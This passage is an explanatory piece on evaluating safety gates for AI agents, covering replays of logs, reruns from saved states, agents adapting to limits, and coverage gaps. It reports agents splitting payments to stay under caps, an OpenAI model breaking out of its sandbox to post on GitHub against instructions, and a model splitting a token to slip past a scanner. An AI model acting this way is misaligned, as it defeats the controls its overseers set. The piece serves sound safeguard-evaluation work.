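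*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. Readers could then see that the approval depends on assuming that refusals never cause harm. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) adds that reporting only the range can leave out useful information, because two data sets may give the same range even though only one contains clear evidence about part of the population. The invented company should therefore also report that 1 percent of the runs unaffected by the rule were harmful.

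### Off-policy evaluation

Another approach uses past cases in which the old system did what the new one would do. Statisticians call the general problem off-policy evaluation, which means using records made under an old way of making decisions to estimate how a new one would perform. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines it for language-model agents as estimating, without running a new agent, the average score it would earn. Averaging the scores in the old log gives a badly biased estimate because the new agent would produce different episodes.

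In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed a simple way to test methods for choosing which news story to feature on Yahoo's front page. Yahoo showed some visitors a story picked at random and recorded whether they clicked. To evaluate a new method, the researchers went through these records one at a time and kept only those where the method would have picked the story the visitor saw. They estimated the method's click rate as the share of these remaining records in which the visitor clicked.

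This works because Yahoo picked the stories at random, which makes the records that match the new method a fair sample. If an editor had shown sports stories mainly to sports fans, the matching records would have come from an unrepresentative group of visitors. With about 20 stories available at a time, though, the method keeps only roughly one record in 20, or about 2 million of the 40 million that Li and colleagues had. Over ten days in November 2009, their daily estimates were very close to the click rates that the same choices got from live visitors.

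A gate's past decisions usually lack this randomness. Under the invented company's current rule, every $1,400 payment to a new payee goes through, so the log has no record of the gate holding one, as the proposed rule would. Weighting the records can't help. Weighted methods multiply each outcome by the probability that the new rule would make the logged decision, divided by the probability that the old rule would. The weight for a held payment would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

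The company could create some randomness by sending a random 5 percent of these payments to a human. This is safer than randomly releasing doubtful payments because it only adds checks. Each payment held would get a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. With about 120 such payments in a log, the company would see what the agent did after about six holds, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough to reveal an obvious problem.

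Long episodes make weighting harder because the weights multiply. If a run contains two of these payments, the chance that the gate randomly holds both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, so a run in which both are held would have to count as 400 runs. Gonuguntla points out that over 50 steps such an estimate depends on very few episodes. Weighting is also harder when the agent itself changes, because the new agent can write almost anything at each step and the old agent may never have written the same text.

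*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* proposes training a simulator on the logs and running the new agent inside it. Li and colleagues had warned that simulators are only rough approximations and introduce their own errors. Testing a new gate this way has a further problem, because a simulator trained on logs without refusals has no examples of what happens after a refusal.

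### Two retry gates on 7,200 episodes

Zhao and colleagues instead ran the missing part of each episode. For each rerun, the software restores the agent's environment as it was at a logged step, applies the new rule, and lets the agent continue. Only episodes in which the new rule would refuse something need a rerun.

In the main experiment, an agent ran commands to complete tasks in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from real systems. Its operating rules forbade accessing the network, acquiring extra privileges, and changing files or running destructive commands outside two folders. An episode counted as harmful if the agent broke any of these rules. A second model scored the risk of each command, but the gate in force let every command run.

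The researchers logged 7,200 episodes this way and tested two retry gates, which refuse a command above a certain risk score and let the agent retry up to twice. Gate 1 would have refused at least one command in 14 percent of the episodes, and the stricter gate 2 in 41 percent. The approval rule required harm of at most 25 percent and task completion of at least 37 percent, using 95 percent confidence limits for both figures to allow for chance. The researchers fixed their predictions from the reruns before reading the results of running each gate live on the same 7,200 tasks.

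| Share of episodes with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the reruns | Declined | Approved |
| Decision from the live runs | Declined | Approved |

The log alone was not enough to judge either gate, since both ranges include 25 percent. For example, Gate 2's decisions matched the log throughout 4,271 episodes, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92 episodes, the first refusal came at the last permitted step, so the agent could not continue, and 23 of those had already caused harm. The other 2,837 episodes continued after a refusal. In the worst case, all of them would have been harmful, and the share of harmful episodes would be (387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200, or 45.1 percent. In the reruns, 730 of them were harmful, which gives (387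 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8 percent.

Assuming that refusals never cause harm lowers the worst case to 34.5 percent, the rate of harm in the original log. That is still above the ceiling, so the assumption would not have settled gate 2.

### Counting a retry as a stop

Someone without saved states might treat each refusal as the end of the episode. For gate 1, this gives a harm rate of 24.45 percent, just under the ceiling. Relying on that figure would have meant approving a gate that caused harm in 28.8 percent of the live episodes.

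Counting every refusal as a stop can also understate success, because an agent can still complete its task after a refusal. For gate 2, this shortcut put task success at 33.4 percent, below the required 37 percent. It would have rejected gate 2, which passed in the live runs, and approved the other gate, which failed. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and it leaves out the confidence limits. With those limits, the shortcut would have approved neither gate.

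The estimate is low because it describes the case with the least harm, in which the agent does nothing more after its first refusal. It therefore matches the bottom of the range from the log. For gate 2, the shortcut gives 10.0 percent and the reruns give 15.8 percent, a difference of about 420 episodes in which harm came only after a refusal.

Two other shortcuts also gave the wrong rates. Using the logged outcomes as if the gate had done nothing put harm at 34.5 percent for both gates. Deleting the refused commands and keeping the rest of each episode gave 31.1 and 19.0 percent. Deletion led to the right decision on both gates, but only because its errors of more than two percentage points didn't move either gate's estimated rate across the ceiling. It also keeps the later logged actions, which the agent chose after seeing the results of the deleted commands.

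### The cost of reruns

The reruns used 31,706 calls to the agent's model, about 15 percent of the 204,875 used to run both gates live on all 7,200 tasks. The researchers later calculated that a smaller live test, with 2,232 tasks per gate, would have been enough to reach both decisions in at least 90 percent of random samples. That test would have used about twice as many calls as the reruns.

This saving depends on already having the log, which took another 102,779 calls to record. If a company had to record a log just for the test, the log and reruns together would take more than twice as many calls as the smaller live test. A company that already logs its agents' ordinary work would not need the extra recording calls. Reruns also confine any harm to a restored copy of the environment.

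The company also has to save states before it knows which rule it will want to test. In this experiment, the software saved the sandbox before every command with a risk score above a fixed low level, producing 16,456 saved states that took up 441 gigabytes. The researchers later showed that 6,332 of them, taking up 173 gigabytes, would have been enough to estimate harm. The first command that a gate with a fixed limit refuses must have a higher score than every earlier command. In the made-up episode, any gate that would refuse the fourth command, which scored 0.30, would already have refused the third, which scored 0.97, so the company doesn't need a saved state before the fourth.

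### When a restored run differs from a live one

A rerun is useful only if the restored environment behaves like the original. Zhao and colleagues show that imperfect restoration throws off the overall harm rate by at most the restoration error multiplied by the share of episodes that need reruns. Under gate 2, 41 percent of episodes needed reruns, so if the harm rate in those episodes were off by 5 percentage points, the overall rate would be off by at most about 2 points. When this possible error is as large as the gap between a rule's true harm rate and the company's ceiling, more reruns can't reliably show that the rule is safe.

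In the experiment, live harm was higher than the reruns had predicted in both gates and both further tests, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. These differences were all within the margins the researchers had set beforehand, but a company whose result is very close to its ceiling should still allow for an underestimate of this size.

The evidence comes from a preprint, and all its agents used Qwen models. The agents weren't trying to evade oversight. The software checked that it had restored the files correctly, but a real environment also includes things such as the state of outside services. One of the further tests used a simulated airline booking system instead of a command-line sandbox. The researchers restored each episode by repeating its logged changes to the database, and the reruns predicted harm in 49.8 percent of episodes, which matched the live rate to one decimal place.

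A company that can't save whole environments may still be able to rerun individual incidents. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records each call an agent makes to its model or tools. In a later test, the software returns the recorded results up to a chosen point, then runs the new gate and the following steps live. Chawla and Koul tried it on six simulated incidents, including an oversized refund and a payout to the wrong account. In all six, the test failed without a safeguard in the tool and passed with one.

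Those results are weak evidence of how a real agent would respond to a refusal, because the model in these tests was a fixed stand-in. The recorded results may also be wrong for the new run if they depended on something outside the record, such as a clock or a database. Each recording also tests only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the safeguards' code and found that 110 were undetectable with these recordings. Some of those 110 changed the exact boundary of a limit that the recorded amount exceeded anyway. The invented company could use this method to check that its new rule would hold a particular fake invoice from last year, but not to estimate how much fraud the rule would prevent.

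To rerun whole episodes, the invented company would need a test copy of its payment system, so that no money moved, and the supplier list and inbox as they stood at the time. It would also have to simulate replies from suppliers, because if the gate held a payment and the agent wrote to ask for a purchase order, the log would contain no answer. A simulated reply from a long-standing supplier might be realistic enough, since the company has years of that supplier's letters, but for a fraudster the company may have only one invoice to base a reply on.

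## When agents and people change their behaviour because of the rule

A rerun from a saved state still relies on the log for everything before the first refusal, including which invoices arrived and for how much. The log is a poor guide if the rule would change what agents or people do before it blocks any of their actions.

At the invented company, the simplest way for the agent or staff to learn the new limit is for someone to add it to the agent's instructions or email it to staff. An agent can also work out the limit from refusals. If it keeps notes between runs, it could find an unknown limit anywhere up to $2,500, to the nearest $10, in about eight attempts by halving the range each time.

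The rule can also change which tasks people give the agent. In the replay, the proposed rule held 150 payments. If staff learn that new suppliers' invoices wait for a reviewer, they may pay 60 of them with a company card, leaving 90 for the gate to hold. The manager would see a lighter workload than she predicted, but no gate would check the 60 card payments. The agent may also receive more large payments to known payees. The log contains only 10 that the proposed rule would newly allow, but staff who used to pay such invoices by hand to avoid the review may start giving them to the agent.

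### A $3,000 payment in four parts

Suppose the invented company's log contains a $3,000 payment to a new payee. In the replay, the proposed rule holds the payment. Once the rule is live, an agent that knows the limit splits the invoice into four payments of $750, and all four go through, even though the replay counted the original payment as stopped.

The agent may split a payment without trying to deceive anyone. It has an invoice to pay and a limit on each payment, and four small payments satisfy both. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives a similar example, in which an agent stays within a $1,000 cap by making a $5,000 payment as five transfers. Forrester gives no data on how often agents do this.

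The obvious fix is to limit the running total paid to each payee. One version that works is to hold any payment that would take a payee's total above $1,000 within 30 days of the company first paying it. The first $750 goes through, but the gate holds the other three payments because each would take the total to $1,500. A limit that covered only new payees would miss the second $750, because a payee stops being new after its first payment.

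| Invented example | Limit on each payment | Limit on the 30-day total |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: one payment of $3,000 | 1 stop, nothing paid unseen | 1 stop, nothing paid unseen |
| Live: four payments of $750 | No stops, $3,000 paid unseen | 3 stops, $750 paid unseen |

The replay gives the same result for both rules on this payment. To show the difference between them, the analyst can copy the log, split every payment that the proposed rule held into parts of less than $1,000, and replay both rules on the copy. This test is deliberately pessimistic, since not everyone would split their payments.

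The running total can also hold up honest suppliers. If a new cleaning firm bills $400 a week, the rule would hold its third invoice, which brings the total to $1,200. The ordinary replay predicts such false alarms well, because an honest supplier had no reason to invoice differently. A fraudster could still evade the rule by waiting until the 31st day or sending invoices under two names.

Forrester also suggests tying the payment process to the invoice number and allowing only one process per invoice. That would stop an agent from splitting a genuine invoice, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster from sending four separate invoices. Whichever total the company uses, all its agents have to share it. In another of Forrester's examples, five agents each keep to a limit of one message per customer per day, and the customer gets five messages.

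Reruns from saved states show only some of these changes in behaviour. A rerun shows the agent splitting a payment after the gate refuses it, but misses the case where the agent already knows the limit and splits the payment from the start, because the gate never refuses anything.

### Telling an agent about the gate

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of telling an agent about a gate that ends risky episodes. They ran the agent on the same 400 tasks, with the same random seeds, under three conditions: no gate, a gate that the agent's prompt didn't mention, and the same gate announced in the prompt. They also replayed the gate over logs from runs without it to predict how many episodes it would end.

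| | Episodes ended by the gate, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Predicted by replay | 152 (38.0%) |
| Live, gate not mentioned | 153 (38.3%) |
| Live, gate announced | 181 (45.3%) |

According to the appendix, the prediction fell short of the result under the announced gate by 7.25 percentage points, or 152 episodes. The 95 percent interval runs from 2.2 to 12.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The result under the unannounced gate, which served as a control, agreed with the replay, so the error under the announced gate probably came from the changed prompt and not from a fault in the replay.

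The warned agent triggered the gate more often, although the warning might have been expected to make it more careful. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why, and they say the test can't separate anticipation of the gate from other effects of changing the prompt. Even an irrelevant sentence might have changed what the agent did, so another set of runs, with a sentence of similar length about something else, would help to separate the two.

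The extra stops matter to a company even if the reason for them is unclear, because each one is an unfinished task. The announced gate left 29 more unfinished tasks than the replay had predicted.

### Lucas's critique and performative prediction

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for comparing policies with equations estimated from past data, such as how much firms invest under a given tax. He argued that these equations describe decisions people made while expecting a particular policy, and that the equations change under another policy because people have reason to decide differently. For example, a firm that expects a tax credit for new machinery to expire soon will hurry to buy, while a firm that thinks the credit is permanent can wait, so data on the first firm are a poor guide to the second.

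Lucas's remedy was to start from what the policy doesn't change, such as people's aims and the means available to them, and work out what they would do under the new policy. A fraudster targeting the invented company wants to get as much money as possible without a human looking. Under the current limit, the fraudster would submit invoices of up to $2,500. Under the proposed limit, the fraudster would either submit invoices of up to $1,000 as a new payee or pose as a supplier the company already knows. This reasoning predicts the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on how many fraudsters know the rule.

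Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) treat the same difficulty as a problem in machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when people act on it and so influence the outcome it was meant to predict. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that their theory assumes the data respond smoothly to changes in the model, rather than starting from people's preferences, as related theories do.

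In their notation, D stands for the link between a model and the data that arise when people use it. Applied to rules, D(rule) means the records that come in while that rule is in force, and loss means the cost of the rule's misses and false alarms:

```
backtest:      average loss of the new rule on D(old rule)
live result:   average loss of the new rule on D(new rule)
```

The two are certain to agree when D doesn't depend on the rule. When D does depend on it, a company might try to keep up with the changes by revising the rule on fresh records every quarter. Perdomo and colleagues study when such repeated retraining converges. They call the model it converges to performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best choice for the data that its own use produces.

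Whether a rule settles depends on how strongly people respond to it. Suppose the invented company's fraudsters typically invoice $600 plus half the current limit, and each quarter the manager sets the new limit $100 below last quarter's typical fake invoice. Starting from $2,500, her limit falls to $1,750, then $1,375, and settles at $1,000. But if fraudsters always invoice $50 below the limit, her limit falls by $150 every quarter until the gate sends every payment to a human.

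A stable rule may not be the best one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss after counting the changes it causes. The optimal model's loss can be much lower than the stable model's. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) states that simple retraining may never settle on a model, or may settle on one far from the optimum.

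In the invented example, a limit of $800 would lower the typical fake invoice from $1,100 to $1,000. That saving might justify the extra reviews, but the manager never considers it, because each quarter she assumes the invoices will be like the last quarter's.

### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

A stock-market rule that lasted four trading days is a well-studied case in which people may have acted on a limit before the market reached it. Between June and August 2015, the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45 percent. That December, the China Securities Regulatory Commission announced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index rose or fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

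The rule took effect on 1 January 2016. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed after a pause, and by 1:33 the fall had reached 7 percent. On Thursday 7 January, the index hit the 5 percent limit at 9:42 a.m. and the 7 percent limit at 9:58, after only 14 minutes of actual trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). That evening the regulator suspended the rule, saying it had amplified the market's swings.

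Replaying the rule on 2015 data would have given some warning. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. That count suggests the thresholds were low for such a volatile market. It can't show whether the rule would speed up selling, because traders in 2015 did not have to worry about such a halt.

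In 2016, traders changed their behaviour because of a rule that halted trading when an index fell to a set limit. A trader who sees the index nearing the limit knows that she may soon be unable to sell, so she sells at once, which pushes the index closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled it in 1994 and showed that traders who would otherwise spread their sales over time bring them forward when a halt is near.

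Several studies find the effect in China. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of trading in individual shares. Prices tended to fall further as the market neared either limit, and the effect was stronger near the 7 percent limit. This fits the theory, because reaching that limit stops trading for the rest of the day, which is worse for traders than the 15-minute halt at the other limit. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which volatility rises sharply near the limit and makes a halt more likely, and they report that their data support the model.

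Jian, Zhu and colleagues found more mixed results in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They studied minute-by-minute data on index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index. Close to the 5 percent limit, the price fell in only about half of the minutes and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly, but sudden jumps became more likely. For the CSI 300 contract, each percentage point closer to the limit added about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a jump in the next minute, which averaged 1.6 percent. Trading volume also rose near the limit.

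To check whether any steep fall would produce the same pattern, Jian and colleagues examined five trading days in June 2015, when the index twice dropped more than 5 percent without a circuit breaker in force. Distance from the imaginary limit had no significant effect on jumps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the June estimate pointed in the same direction as the January one and was a little under half its size. Judging by the published p-values, chance alone would produce a difference between the two estimates at least that large more than one time in five. The January estimate for the CSI 300 contract also rests on only 10 jumps.

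Investors had other reasons to sell that week. After the crash of 2015, the regulator had banned large shareholders from selling for six months, and the ban was about to expire. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports that some analysts expected over 1 trillion yuan of shares to flood the market. BOFIT attributes part of the fall to the expiring ban and lists a weak survey of purchasing managers as another possible cause. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the circuit-breaker model, told MIT Sloan that the Chinese experiment was clearly unsuccessful but asked "what was the cause behind it?" Research on trading limits in other markets is divided. Jian and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found no magnet effect.

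The rule probably sped up selling close to the limits, since studies of different instruments find some form of this effect. It is much less certain how much of the week's fall the rule caused, because all the evidence comes from two bad days when investors had other reasons to sell.

### Rules that people have little reason to evade

People and agents adapt to many rules far less than traders adapted to the circuit breaker. To get round a rule, someone has to know about it, want to avoid it and have another way to do what it stops. China's traders knew the exact limits, could lose money by waiting and could sell early. A genuine supplier who sends the invented company a $1,400 invoice doesn't know that a human will look at it and would hardly mind. An agent also can't anticipate a gate that its prompt doesn't mention if it remembers nothing from earlier runs. In the experiment by Zhao and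 colleagues, the unannounced gate ended only one more episode than the replay had predicted.

Announcing the gate had no visible effect on harm in that experiment. Harm occurred in 10 of 400 episodes under each condition, but with so few cases, the true rate in each could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.5 percent. Harm was also no lower with the unannounced gate than with no gate, so the experiment could hardly show whether announcing a working gate weakens it.

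For the payment rule, this reply is much stronger for the workload prediction than for the harm prediction. False alarms come from honest people, so the replayed figure of 0.9 percent should stay fairly accurate. An agent that misreads $1,400 as $14,000 will also do so whatever the limit is. Fraudsters are the most likely to change their behaviour. If half of the 30 fraudsters caught in the replay had split their invoices, the share of fraud caught would have fallen from 60 to 30 percent. The manager should report both figures.

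### Checking for changed behaviour

A company can test its agent's response before launch by copying the design of Zhao and colleagues. It runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the announcement, in a test copy of the payment system, and compares the stops and the number and amounts of payments. If the company plans to put the limit in the agent's instructions or in the text of a refusal, the test should use that exact wording. Detecting small effects takes many runs. With 400 tasks, the interval around the difference was 10 percentage points wide, and halving it would take about 1,600 tasks.

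Paired runs can't show how staff and fraudsters will respond to the rule, so the company also has to compare the number of payments held after launch with the number the replay predicted. At the invented company, the replay predicts 150 held payments in 10,000. If only chance were at work, the live figure would usually fall between about 126 and 174. If the gate holds only 90, something has changed, though it may only be that the company took on fewer new suppliers. The manager can check by looking only at payments to new payees. If the number of these payments is steady but more of them fall between $800 and $1,000, or more payees receive several payments in the same month, people are probably working round the limit. If the rule starts in some departments before others, she can also compare the departments that have it with those that don't over the same months.

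A matching total is reassuring but not conclusive, because two changes can cancel out. Twenty split payments would lower the count by 20, and 20 extra invoices from new suppliers would restore it.

The gate may also stop fewer payments because some fraudsters give up when they learn that a human checks new payees, which the replay could not have predicted. To tell deterrence from evasion, the manager needs the company's total losses to invoice fraud, including payments made by card or by hand. If those losses fall along with the number of stops, the rule may be working better than the backtest suggested. If the losses stay the same, the fraud has probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't catch.

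## Rules for situations the records do not contain

Suppose the invented company's agent will soon be able to buy small services, such as translations and credit checks, from other companies' agents. The manager writes a rule in advance that holds any payment to one of these agents if it is over $200 or would take the day's total to that agent over $500. When she replays the rule over the log of 10,000 payments, it holds none of them, because the company's agent has never paid another agent.

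In the backtest, the rule raises no false alarms and catches no fraud, just like a rule that does nothing. But the log lacks coverage, meaning cases of the kind that a rule is supposed to govern. It contains no payments of the kind this rule is for, so zero matches is no evidence against the rule's benefit.

### Three reasons for finding nothing

Before the manager blames coverage, she has to rule out two other explanations.

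| Why the replay found nothing | Invented example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The case never arose | The agent had no way to pay other agents last year | Find out when the agent gained the ability |
| The case arose, but the log omits it | The agent bought translations on a website with a company card, which the gate doesn't see | Compare the log with card and bank statements |
| The case is in the log, but the rule's wording missed it | The log lists a translation firm's agent under the firm's name, as an ordinary supplier | Search the log with a looser condition and read what turns up |

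The analyst can also add a made-up entry that the rule should stop, such as a $300 payment to another company's agent. If the replay doesn't stop it, the rule's wording or the software is faulty. If the replay does stop it, the rule works on at least one clear case, but real agent payments could still appear in the log in a form the rule doesn't recognise.

### The rule of three

If the case really never arose, the length of the log puts a limit on how common it can have been. Suppose each payment has the same small chance *p* of being a certain kind of fraud, independently of the others. The chance that *n* payments include no such fraud is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

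```
(1 − p)^n  =  0.05
n · ln(1 − p)  =  ln(0.05)  ≈  −3
p  ≈  3 / n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if the invented company finds no case in 10,000 payments, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That still allows about three cases a year if the company makes 10,000 payments a year, and one of them could be very large. If it checks only 100 payments and finds no case, the limit is 3 percent.

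The calculation assumes that the payments are independent. If they came from 1,000 runs, and a fault in a run tends to affect every payment in it, the company effectively has 1,000 observations and can only put a limit of 3 in 1,000 on the share of faulty runs. The calculation also assumes that investigators would have noticed even a single case. If they recognise only half of these frauds, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

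The most important assumption here is that the future will resemble the log. The log contains no payments to other agents because the company's agent couldn't make them. Once it can, it might make 500 a month. A log of a million old payments would give an upper limit of 3 in a million for the rate of payments to other agents, but the manager couldn't use that limit to predict next month's rate.

### What replay can still measure

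Replay is more useful for a rule against an unprecedented harm if the rule also affects ordinary work. Suppose the manager worries that a fault could make the agent pay out money in an endless loop. This has never happened, but she proposes to hold all further payments once the agent has paid out $20,000 within an hour. In the replay, the rule raises a false alarm in 14 separate hours of the year, all at the end of a month, when the company settles its regular invoices.

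The manager now knows how many reviews the rule would require, and she can try other limits. At $45,000, for example, the replay might produce no false alarms, but a faulty agent could pay out more than twice as much before triggering the gate. She can't learn from the replay how much harm either limit would prevent, because the log contains no runaway agent.

The rule on payments between agents is harder to assess. Replaying the log shows that this rule wouldn't interfere with the company's existing invoices, whereas a badly worded one might. But the false alarms that matter will come from honest payments to other agents, and the log has none of those either.

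### Auto mode on ambiguous tasks

Tests of auto mode, Claude Code's permission classifier, show how much error rates can change with the cases tested. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 128 prompts covering four kinds of DevOps work (running and updating software systems). The prompts made the user's aim clear but not the limits of the permission. They left it unclear what the agent should act on, how far the damage from a mistake could spread, or how risky the action was. For example, a prompt like this might ask an agent to delete old files without specifying which ones.

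The agents took 253 actions that changed something. The researchers compared auto mode's decisions with an answer key and found that auto mode had let through 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped (95 percent interval, 74 to 87 percent).

Anthropic's figure was 17 percent, based on overeager actions that people had noticed in its employees' real sessions. Ji and colleagues see no contradiction, because they used a very different set of tasks. They deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so their 81 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use.

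The two tests also counted different actions. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions. Ji and colleagues counted a harmful edit as a miss even though the classifier never checked it. The classifier still missed 70 percent on the 160 actions it did check, so the unchecked edits explain only a small part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the harder tasks, and perhaps from a stricter view of what the user had authorised.

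The unchecked edits mattered most when the task was to clean up leftover files and resources, where auto mode missed 93 percent. When the command-line tool the agent expected was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that record the system's state instead, which could have the same effect. A log of the classifier's decisions would omit those edits, so a replay over it would miss any harm they caused.

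A company's miss rate will depend on its mix of cases. If a tenth of its dangerous actions resembled the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, auto mode would miss about 23 percent of them. If half resembled the stress test, auto mode would miss 49 percent. A company about to give its agents a new kind of work can't learn this mix from its log.

The classifier also raised more false alarms in the stress test, where it stopped 31.9 percent of the harmless actions it checked, compared with 0.4 percent of ordinary tool calls in Anthropic's test. A false-alarm rate measured by replaying a log is therefore reliable only for work similar to the work in that log.

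Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026, and Anthropic may have changed the classifier since. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Its users therefore include many people whose work may not resemble that of the employees in Anthropic's test.

### A new model on an old log

A company can lose coverage by switching its agent to a new model. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the same inputs and random seeds as in 99 logged episodes to see whether it would take the same actions. It reproduced none of the episodes. The original model reproduced all 99, so the method was not at fault. Small technical changes had nearly the same effect as a new model. Changing the low-level code that does the calculations left only 2 episodes intact, and changing the numerical precision left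 1.

By the rule of three, a result of 0 in 99 means the new model would probably reproduce fewer than 3 percent of such episodes. Zhao and colleagues give a limit of 3.7 percent because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end instead of 5 percent at one.

This is a strict test, since one different action anywhere in an episode counts as a failure, even though the new model's actions may be just as safe. Zhao and colleagues don't estimate how much harm the new model would do. But a company that replays a rule over the old log is testing it on an agent it no longer runs.

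### Failures that earlier models never attempted

New models may also try things that earlier ones didn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model that can work unaided for very long periods. Previous models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept looking for a way out.

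In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

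If OpenAI had tested a rule against such escapes on its earlier models' logs, it would probably have found little or nothing for the rule to stop. Anyone who took that as evidence against the rule might have dropped it shortly before it was needed.

In another case, the model got around an existing control. It was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. An agent that splits a $3,000 invoice into four payments exploits the same weakness, because the gate checks each action separately.

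OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Few companies would have found a similar event in their own logs.

### Tests built from incidents

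Once a new kind of failure has occurred, a company can turn it into a test. OpenAI did this with failures it had observed and reports that better performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no figures.

OpenAI also rebuilt a few of the environments where the model had misbehaved and ran it there again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI says everything they missed was low in severity. One of the misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low severity may partly reflect luck.

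A rerun of an incident can also make a safeguard look better than it is. OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same bad action again, either by chance or because the rebuilt environment is imperfect. If the model behaves well this time, the run doesn't test the safeguard. The analyst should repeat each incident several times and count only the runs in which the model tried something it shouldn't.

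Incident tests are realistic, but they are few and cover only failures that somebody noticed, and a safeguard designed around them may overfit to them. The invented company could change the details of each incident, such as the amount or the order of the steps, to see whether the rule still works. Since it has no incidents involving payments between agents, it would have to start with cases published by other companies.

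### Scenarios written from a requirement

A company can also invent cases before anything goes wrong. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes ASSERT, an open-source tool that generates test conversations from a written requirement. The tool varies the request, the records involved and the pressure the user puts on the agent. It then runs the real agent through these conversations and records the agent's tool calls. A judge can use them to check, for example, whether the agent verified a customer's authority before opening a file.

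In Microsoft's demonstration, a bank's support agent needed verified authorisation to read or change any record with a sensitive risk level. The gate enforced this correctly for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage records and client records were added later and never called it. A log of the gate's decisions would have contained nothing about loans, so replaying it could not have revealed the gap. The generated conversations revealed it because the requirement covered every kind of record.

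On 72 fixed prompts, the agent's violation rate was 8 percent. A warning in its instructions reduced that to 6 percent, and a rule covering all the services reduced it to zero without blocking legitimate requests. Even if all 72 prompts tested the requirement, the true failure rate could still be up to about 4 percent by the rule of three. The text of the rule is better evidence than the count, because the rule blocks every record with a sensitive risk level. However, the published rule treats a record with no risk level as standard, so it would allow access to a sensitive record that somebody had forgotten to mark.

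Generated cases can also include legitimate requests, which gives a company some idea of how often a rule would raise false alarms in an activity missing from its log. Microsoft ran a second test with 120 new requests, in which some users claimed an authority they couldn't prove. Stricter instructions and a separate classifier each eliminated the violations. However, the agent mishandled 47 percent of legitimate requests under the stricter instructions, compared with 27 percent under the classifier, the same rate as the original agent.

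Microsoft cautions that these results illustrate a way of working and don't show how common such failures are in real use. They also can't show what share of a rule's stops would be right there, because the tool and its users decide how many cases of each kind to include.

The share of frauds caught has a different weakness, because it covers only the frauds somebody thought of. If the manager assumes frauds will be large, she will probably write both the rule and the test cases around large payments. Someone else should write the test cases, preferably without having seen the rule.

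### Altered histories

An analyst can also keep most of a real log and change one thing, as in the copy of the invented company's log with every held payment split into smaller parts. To test the rule on payments between agents, she might take 300 real payments for small services, mark the payees as agents and vary the amounts. The dates, prices and number of purchases would be more realistic than in a fully invented set.

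Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, tested a governance rule by altering an AI system's evidence in simulated market histories. The rule decides how much weight to give the AI's investment recommendations compared with an existing method:

```
final decision  =  w × AI recommendation  +  (1 − w) × existing recommendation
```

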